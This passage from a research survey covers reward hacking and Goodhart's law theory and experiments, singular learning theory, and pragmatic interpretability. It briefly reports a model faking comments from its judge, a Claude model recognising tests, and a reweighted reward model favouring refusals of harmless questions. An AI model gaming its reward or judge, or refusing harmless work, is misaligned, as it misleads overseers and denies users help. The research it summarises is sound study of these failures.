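| Regressional | The proxy is an imperfect guide, so the highest scores are partly luck or irrelevant features | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, not the best ones |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in the normal range but not at the extremes | Longer answers are better up to a point, and after that they ramble |
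| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim games the proxy | A student cheats in an exam and gets a high mark without learning anything |

*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as the easiest to deal with, because someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount high scores accordingly. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since a system may behave well across the range anyone has checked and then change sharply beyond it. The list helps people describe a failure, but it does not show how far they can optimise a given proxy before it fails.

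### When one reward is hackable relative to another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Here J₁ and J₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under each reward.

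Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because the robot can never raise its score by making the house worse overall, although it may leave the kitchen dirty.

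This works only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. If it cleans just the bedroom, its proxy score is 1 and its true score is 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, its proxy score is 0.9 and its true score is 1.9. The bedroom policy has the higher proxy score but the lower true score, so the proxy is hackable.

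Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if policies can vary their action probabilities freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so if two such functions do not increase in the same direction, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because small changes are possible there too. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

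The theorem has a modest consequence for training in practice. It applies more or less directly to language models, because they sample their words at random, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". But nearly every reward is hackable in this sense, so the result doesn't help an engineer distinguish her reward from others. The theorem also gives no probability that training will find a bad policy and no estimate of how bad it would be. The definition even counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and true rewards. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, but training on dishes would not lead there. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice.

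The theorem shows that a designer cannot make a simplified reward safe under unlimited optimisation just by choosing it carefully. She must also limit which policies the system can reach or how hard it optimises. Doing that well requires knowing how much optimisation is too much.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, measured over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

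Measuring the true goal would have required a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised against a smaller model and checked the results with the large one.

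They optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the small proxy reward model picks the one it scores highest. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, the winner was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, the winner was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Scores on single questions jump about like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

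To put both methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original one. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over the new policy's answers, where P is the probability of an answer under the new policy and Q is its probability under the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

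- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward changes as follows.

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold reward |
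|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) = 2. By d = 4, the answers are no better than the chatbot's first attempts. With reinforcement learning, the logarithm delays the peak to d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 20 for the same invented values. The real experiments also showed that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to spoil them. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

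Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions still fitted when they went on to n = 60,000.

Some of their other results are useful to engineers. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

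Gao and colleagues interpreted the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's list. To model regressional Goodhart, suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, with both the gold reward and the noise normally distributed. An answer that scores x above average on the proxy is then, on average, x·G/(G + N) above average on the gold reward, where G and N are the variances of the gold reward and the noise. If the variances are equal, half of any proxy gain is noise on average. But the gold reward still rises, so regressional Goodhart alone cannot produce the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

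This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The large reward model is also only a stand-in. The study could not capture cases in which people's ratings differ from what they want, and its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### Heavy tails and light tails

Developers who train with a KL penalty hope it will keep the chatbot's answers close to the kind that the reward model judges accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when the penalty is enough. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error, and found that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are.

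A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function e^(−at) with a > 0. Wealth is the usual example. A distribution whose tail falls exponentially or faster, such as the normal distribution, is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

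The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely produces an answer with an enormous reward. The table shows the penalty for this under two invented distributions. In every case, the policy gains at least 10 units of average reward by making an extreme reward more likely.

| Reward to exceed | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence if the old probability was t⁻³ (heavy) | KL divergence if the old probability was e⁻ᵗ (light) |
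|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| t = 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls almost to zero as the rewards become more extreme, because the old policy already produced such rewards fairly often. With the light tail, it stays near 10. If the extreme rewards come from the reward model's errors, the new policy is no more useful than the old one, since it gives the same answers at least 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

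Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. Independence means that good and bad answers are equally prone to error. They say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption, which the result about heavy tails does not need.

Selecting for high scores can fail even if the reward model's errors average out at every level of quality. Suppose the model makes large random errors about middling answers, those within one unit of average quality, and none about the rest. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling answers that were overrated by chance, so the chosen answers are hardly ever more than one unit above average, however hard one selects.

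Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for an increase of about 13 in the KL divergence.

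This evidence is limited because Kwa and colleagues measured the whole proxy reward rather than the error itself, the two models are small by current standards, and nobody can search all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. It also raises a puzzle, because with light tails and independent errors the true value should not fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are most likely not independent, perhaps because the features that fool a reward model also make answers worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. Without the theorem, nobody would have had a particular reason to compare the two sets of measurements.

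Other theorists reached related results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) presents a version without the independence assumption.

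*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n sampling avoids the severe failure that a KL penalty allows. This brings the theory closer to practice, where engineers choose between the two methods. One simple reason for the result is that choosing among n answers can make any one answer at most n times as likely. With n = 1,000, best-of-n can raise a probability of one in a billion to at most one in a million, whereas the policy in the table's first row raised it to one in a hundred.

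### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, including Joar Skalse, first author of the hackability paper, studied the fall in true reward in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used environments small enough to analyse completely, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and optimised the proxy more and more strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. By Skalse's theorem, most of these pairs were presumably hackable, so many more could go wrong than did.

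Their explanation is geometric. If one plots each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy points roughly the same way as the true reward, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Eventually the policy hits a face of the solid and has to move along it. This still increases the proxy reward but may reduce the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again, so harder optimisation is riskier.

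This led them to a rule for when to stop optimising. If a designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, she can compute how far optimisation can go before any true reward within that angle could start to fall. The rule prevented the fall in all their experiments. But because it is conservative, it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the available reward, depending on the environment.

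The method is mostly theoretical for large language models, because a developer would need to estimate the angle and know how often the model visits each of an astronomical number of states. If she set the limit on the angle too low, the guarantee would no longer hold. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method where avoiding the fall is essential.

### Theory and measurement in one paper

By 2026 some researchers were doing both the theoretical and the empirical work themselves. Gao and colleagues had reported that their curves varied less regularly with the amount of comparison data than with the size of the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, at MIT, investigated this irregularity in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

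They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy picks one after seeing M comparisons, with KL divergence at most K from a policy that knows nothing about the rewards. They prove that it can beat the average by at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The formula combines two limits. With normally distributed rewards, a policy that has moved by K can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). Independently of that, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of so many random draws is only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

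The first limit explains why the best-of-n curves that Gao and colleagues measured initially rise in proportion to d. Aouad and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to work from 2016 on how statisticians mislead themselves by picking the most striking result. The second limit gives engineers a rule of thumb. The distance a policy may move should grow like the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller distance wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

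They tested the prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward rose almost exactly in line with √(log M). Returns diminish very quickly, since 500 times as much data increases √(log M) by only about 40%. The result also held when they made the preferences noisy, which changed a third of the labels.

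The data rule out much faster growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the smallest proxy, the two curves explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. The difference was clearer for the larger proxies without noise. Aouad and colleagues imitated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had already sampled, so they did not test a real training run, and they used no human judges.

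The theory also gives only an upper bound on the gain, so it accounts for the rise and a plateau but not the fall, which still lacks a derivation. Gao and colleagues interpret β as a measure of extremal Goodhart, and Karwowski and colleagues explain how a fall can occur, but none of this work shows why the fall should follow βd² for one method and βd log d for the other.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a model close to that of Aouad and colleagues to study much worse outcomes. They grant that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually correct the objective. They then give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective provably causes catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the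 right amount both prevents the catastrophe and gives valuable results. As with Gao's curve, the best amount of optimisation is somewhere in the middle. The practical importance of the result depends on whether real tasks satisfy the conditions, which a proof cannot establish.

### Who used whose results

Experimenters took mainly concepts from the theorists. Gao and colleagues devote a section to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants and say they hope for more work "bridging conceptual and empirical alignment research". They cite Skalse and colleagues only in a list of theoretical models and do not use the theorem. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also cites the hackability paper but explains reward hacking informally, as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The informal idea suits the paper's purpose better because it separates flawed scoring rules from bugs in the environment, which need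 different repairs.

Theorists borrowed more specific things from the experimenters. One of Kwa's theorems generalises a consequence of the formula for noise in Gao's appendix, and Kwa and colleagues tried to explain an anomaly in the curves. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the measured square-root relation to interpret its mathematical bounds. Aouad and colleagues began with a gap that Gao had pointed out, and also cite the hackability theorem and Karwowski's geometry.

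Experimenters also built on the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result is weak evidence for the formula's exact form.

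Some of the exchange happened through individual researchers. Skalse and Garrabrant had both worked with Evan Hubinger on the 2019 paper about learned goals. David Krueger, who shared first authorship of the hackability paper with Skalse, later co-wrote an experimental paper on reducing over-optimisation by combining several reward models. Drake Thomas, who co-wrote the heavy-tail theorems, has since worked at Anthropic.

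It is less clear that the theorems have changed how developers train models. Gao's measurements came from a developer, but the KL penalty was in use before any of the theory described here, and none of these papers shows a company choosing its settings because of a theorem. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), on training image generators, describes a heavy KL penalty as a common remedy but says it slows progress on the true goal as well as the proxy. Its own solution is an ordinary engineering repair to a mechanism that is supposed to limit overconfident updates.

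The theory has been more useful for interpreting results. It explains three things that curve fitting alone would not have established: why the true score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, why independent noise of the usual kind cannot make it fall, and why a small KL divergence does not prove that a policy is safe.

Adversarial Goodhart remains the least studied of the four variants here. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could manipulate the proxy. The baseline model at Google DeepMind already did something close to that when it faked comments from its judge.

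## Singular learning theory and the study of what neural networks learn

The work on over-optimisation compares scores, which do not show what a network has learned. The warehouse robot that drives to the green lamp and the one that drives north have the same training record. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, offers a way to describe how two such solutions differ. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it for more than twenty years. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures the effective complexity of a solution a model has learned. Timaeus, an organisation that applies the theory to AI alignment, has worked with collaborators to develop this measure into a tool for examining trained networks.

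### Many parameter settings, one function

A tiny network that multiplies its input x by a parameter a and then by a parameter b can compute 6x with a = 2 and b = 3, with a = 1 and b = 6, or with any other pair whose product is 6. These pairs all give the same outputs, so they fit any data equally well. Roughly speaking, statisticians call a model singular when different parameter settings can give the same predictions, and regular when every setting gives different predictions. Neural networks are singular in many ways at once. In many networks, for instance, doubling the parameters that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged.

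Training lowers a network's loss, which is its average error on the training examples. The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much the parameters can vary near a solution without raising the loss much. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

If moving a single parameter by u raises the loss by u², u must stay below ε^(1/2) to keep the increase below ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises only by u⁴, the limit is ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A regular model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out, while a singular one can have a much smaller λ.

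The tiny network has two parameters but a λ of 1/2, because the data determine only their product. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives a formula for λ in larger networks of this kind, though it calls the coefficient "extremely unintuitive". For a network that passes 100 inputs through 10 hidden units to 100 outputs, λ is ½ × 10 × (200 − 10) = 950, compared with 1,000 for a regular model with the same 2,000 parameters.

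### A simple solution against an accurate one

Most of the theory is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and shifts probability towards the ones that predict the data well. If the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, n examples multiply the probability of a setting with loss L by e^(−nL), before rescaling. Settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss in their neighbourhood fit the data almost equally well, and they fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ. So the whole neighbourhood has a probability of roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

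F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy gets almost all the probability. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.099 and λ = 100.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 11,051 | A |
| 670,000 | 67,671 | 67,672 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 100,382 | B |

The learner favours A, which is simpler but less accurate, until n/log n reaches 50/0.001 = 50,000, which happens at about 670,000 examples. The change is abrupt, since 11,000 more examples around that point shift the odds from about 150 to 1 for A to about 150 to 1 for B.

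### The argument for safety

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), builds a safety argument on this crossover. Companies align their models mainly by choosing training data, such as examples of good behaviour or human preferences between answers. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines what the network does in new situations. Even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that it has the lowest loss, a learner with a limited number of examples may settle on a shortcut that usually looks the same. Tests that resemble the training data would barely distinguish the two.

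Developers have far more than 670,000 examples, which can remove the problem. After a trillion independent examples, a loss gap of 0.001 would outweigh any difference in λ below about 36 million. But if A and B differ only in situations so rare that the average loss changes by a billionth, a difference of 37 in λ is enough to keep A ahead. The argument is therefore strongest for rare situations, which matter a great deal for safety.

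Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that experiments have been enough so far. People built the first steam engines without a theory of heat, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland made the same comparison in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025). This history is a reason to expect that some theory will be needed, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede in their position paper that the understanding needed for safety may be beyond reach.

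A more immediate gap in the argument is that developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and follows a single, slightly noisy path towards lower loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that this path need not end at the most probable solution. To find out whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning, researchers first had to measure λ in real networks.

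### How to measure the coefficient

Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a method in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). A program takes a trained network and lets its parameters wander. Each step moves them slightly towards lower loss, adds a random kick and pulls them back towards the starting point. The program records the loss along the way. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start),

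where β controls how strongly the loss confines the walk.

A one-parameter example shows why this works. If moving the parameter by u raises the loss by cu², the average rise during the walk is 1/(2nβ), provided that the pull towards the starting point is weak. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any positive c, so each direction of this kind adds 1/2 to the estimate, however steep it is. A direction with no effect on the loss adds zero.

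Researchers can also measure the local learning coefficient for one part of a network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. *From Global to Local* (2025) checks the sampling on networks that, unlike large language models, are simple enough for a formula to give the exact coefficient.

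### Stages of development in small transformers

In the best-known experiment, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) estimated the coefficient λ throughout the training of two small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, had to work out a hidden linear rule from examples. The researchers drew a boundary wherever the λ curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages for each model, and then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

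In the first 900 steps, the language model learned which word fragment usually follows the current one. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four fragments. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a pair of mechanisms that lets a model repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Anna Keller" has already appeared, the model can predict "Keller" the next time it sees "Anna". The researchers had not set up their procedure to look for this circuit.

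The other model is perhaps more interesting for safety. At first it did not use its examples, but by step 40,000 it had learned to. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so an ordinary test on typical inputs would have missed the decline. The estimated λ fell markedly during this period, as many parameters in the last layers collapsed to zero.

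These are correlations in two small models, though Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training from different starting points. They found no significant change in either model to explain the fifth stage. In the theory's usual picture of learning, λ rises as the solution becomes more accurate, which does not explain the stages where λ fell. A fall in λ at constant loss would lower the free energy, but there is still no full explanation.

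In another experiment, Liam Carroll and colleagues used gradient descent to train transformers on the same type of task. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to a memorised one with a higher coefficient. The free-energy formula predicts this order for a Bayesian learner as it sees more data.

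### Larger models

Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, reported that in 2024 the group verified key predictions of the theory and extended its techniques to models with billions of parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an independent check on measurements made with these techniques, with funding from the AI Security Institute. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters.

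They checked this by rounding every parameter to one of a limited number of values. A solution that leaves its parameters more freedom to vary should tolerate coarser rounding, and the theory predicts that the number of bits needed per parameter rises in proportion to λ. For each training checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Over a large range of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ, and a linear fit explained 98% of the variation.

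The result is encouraging but easier to obtain than it sounds, because both quantities increase during training and would correlate even if they had little to do with each other. The fits also leave out some stages. Urdshals and colleagues describe the relationship as linear in both the number of values and the number of bits, but it can be exactly linear in only one of them, since the number of values doubles with each bit. They warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

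Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a harder test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a network carry out a computation and how. They examined how Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, closes nested brackets. They divided the model into 144 components and, without using any measurement from singular learning theory, identified 26 that perform this task. When they erased the information those components store about open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Erasing the same amount of randomly chosen information left accuracy at about 60%.

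They then tested whether the coefficient identifies the components that matter by comparing each component's coefficient in the finished model with how much the predictions changed when they removed that component. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It dropped to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although they had not identified the relevant components for such text.

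The study also found problems with the estimation method. With standard settings, the sampler moved each parameter by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When the sampler was pulled back towards that solution strongly enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull. Ji and colleagues therefore confined their samples to a region where the predictions stayed the same. There, ordinary curvature, which statisticians can calculate without singular learning theory, accounted for nearly the whole estimate. At one typical setting, everything else contributed a median of 0.032%. The estimate also kept growing as they changed the setting equivalent to nβ, because the network had no clear divide between constrained and free directions.

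During training, changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But pairing each component's curvature with the median importance of all the components still gave a correlation of 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. The experiment used one model and one artificial task, but it is the closest to an independent replication at this scale, and it confirms only part of what the smaller experiments suggested.

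### From reading networks to changing them

Researchers at Resolution, a new organisation formed by people from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute's alignment team, have used the same kind of sampling to change what a model learns. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) started with a 9-billion-parameter reward model that, like many reward models, gave higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training comparisons would affect the model's errors on a benchmark.

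The researchers calculated the susceptibility, −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), as the model's parameters varied. Here φ is the loss on part of the benchmark, ℓ is the loss on one training comparison and L is the average training loss. If φ and ℓ tend to fall together, giving that comparison more weight should improve that part of the benchmark. They used the susceptibilities to calculate what weight each comparison needed for the improvement they wanted, then retrained the model with those weights.

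Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer had the more impressive style and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the right answer did, while the overall score hardly changed. So the model relied less on style, as intended. As a side effect, it became much more likely to prefer a refusal on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and accuracy on the easy ones fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this in a further experiment. The weights also worked on models of 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly on one from another family.

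Wang and colleagues measured the gain on the same benchmark they used to choose the weights, which makes a gain easier to achieve. A separate benchmark showed a small loss of 1.4 points, but they had also consulted it when choosing their settings. The result is also only indirect evidence for the learning coefficient. *Patterning* (2026), which introduced the method in small transformers, had targeted the coefficient itself. The larger experiment did not require a value for it, and its calculation is closely related to influence functions, an established way to estimate how training examples affect a model.

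### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse wrote *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) some months after attending a workshop on the theory. He argued that it does not explain why neural networks generalise. He objected that it describes Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent, and that its explanation is close to circular. According to the theory, a network tends to learn the functions its parameters make easy to represent, but the theory does not explain why these functions should be the ones that work on new data.

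The main example in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is a learner with 15 parameters that can represent polynomials of up to the fourth degree. It meets the theory's conditions, but Skalse argued that it has no built-in tendency to generalise well. The same problem appears in a smaller invented example, where a learner predicts (1 + a³)x with a single parameter a. If the true function is x, then a must be near 0, where the loss rises only as a⁶, and λ is 1/6. If the true function is zero everywhere, a must be near −1, where the loss rises as the square of the distance from −1, and λ is 1/2. By the theory's measure, x is therefore simpler than zero, but only because of how the formula is written. Such a learner generalises well only if the true function happens to be one that its formula makes simple.

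One commenter replied that many parameter settings of Skalse's polynomial learner also encode the zero function, so it was unclear which function would be simpler under the theory. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, accepted that a gap exists between what people want from the theory and what it currently provides, and he suggested listing the two side by side in a table. But he considered Skalse's proposed solution to be part of learning theory for singular models too.

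A separate objection is that, according to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the theory's formulas are exact only in the limit of infinite data. In a model with very many parameters, the error at any realistic amount of data could be enormous. Ji and colleagues found no divide between constrained and free directions in Pythia-1B, which is consistent with this objection because it means the sampler did not settle on a single coefficient at the scales they could test.

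Experiments since 2023 have partly answered the objection about gradient descent. In small models, gradient descent can move between solutions much as a Bayesian learner would, though nobody has shown this for a model of commercial size. The circularity objection remains unanswered, because the experiments described here estimate the coefficient only after training has produced a solution. To explain generalisation, the theory would have to predict before training, from the architecture and the data, which solutions will be simple for the network.

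### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving in nearly the opposite direction. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, helped found mechanistic interpretability. The field's most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a whole network into something like a readable program. According to a summary by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks this vision is "probably dead".

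Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team will work directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well and will measure progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems. It recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model a question or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end.

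Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to deal with a Claude model's ability to recognise when it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity, worked better than more complex methods. A team that judged its work by how completely it understood the network might never have made that comparison.

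A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. This is a fair point about great discoveries, but many theories lead nowhere, and the objection gives funders no way to tell in advance which researchers will produce the important ones.

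In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh makes the more specific complaint that the team compares methods that look inside a network with easier methods that treat it as a black box. The team then keeps only the work that beats the easier methods on the chosen score, whether or not it produced any understanding. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving the score.

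### What each yardstick hides

In the reward-model experiment, reweighting gained 14.2 points and produced a list of weights, which allowed Wang and colleagues to find out why their model favored refusals too strongly. SteerRM, which finds formatting features inside a network and suppresses them without retraining, gained as much as 13.2 points on the same kind of question, although on a different model. A team that compared only the scores would consider the methods roughly equal and choose SteerRM because it needs no retraining, overlooking the value of the weights. Goodhart's law also applies to proxy tasks, so the method that scores best on one may have succeeded partly by luck.

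A change in the learning coefficient indicates that something in the network has changed, but researchers still have to find out what. The coefficient also does not distinguish a good solution from a bad one. An engineer who knew the coefficients of the robot that follows the lamp and the robot that drives north would still not know which robot to trust.

An engineer who tests attention heads one at a time and a theorist who adds up their curvatures can both underestimate heads that serve as backups for one another. Eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B back one another up in this way. Removing any one of them has little effect, but removing all eight has a far greater effect than the eight separate removals added together. During training, the sum of the heads' curvatures, as measured by Ji and colleagues, followed the sum of the separate effects, with a correlation of 0.71 between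 their changes. Its correlation with the effect of removing all eight was 0.03.

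## Formal guarantees for AI systems and the engineers' objections

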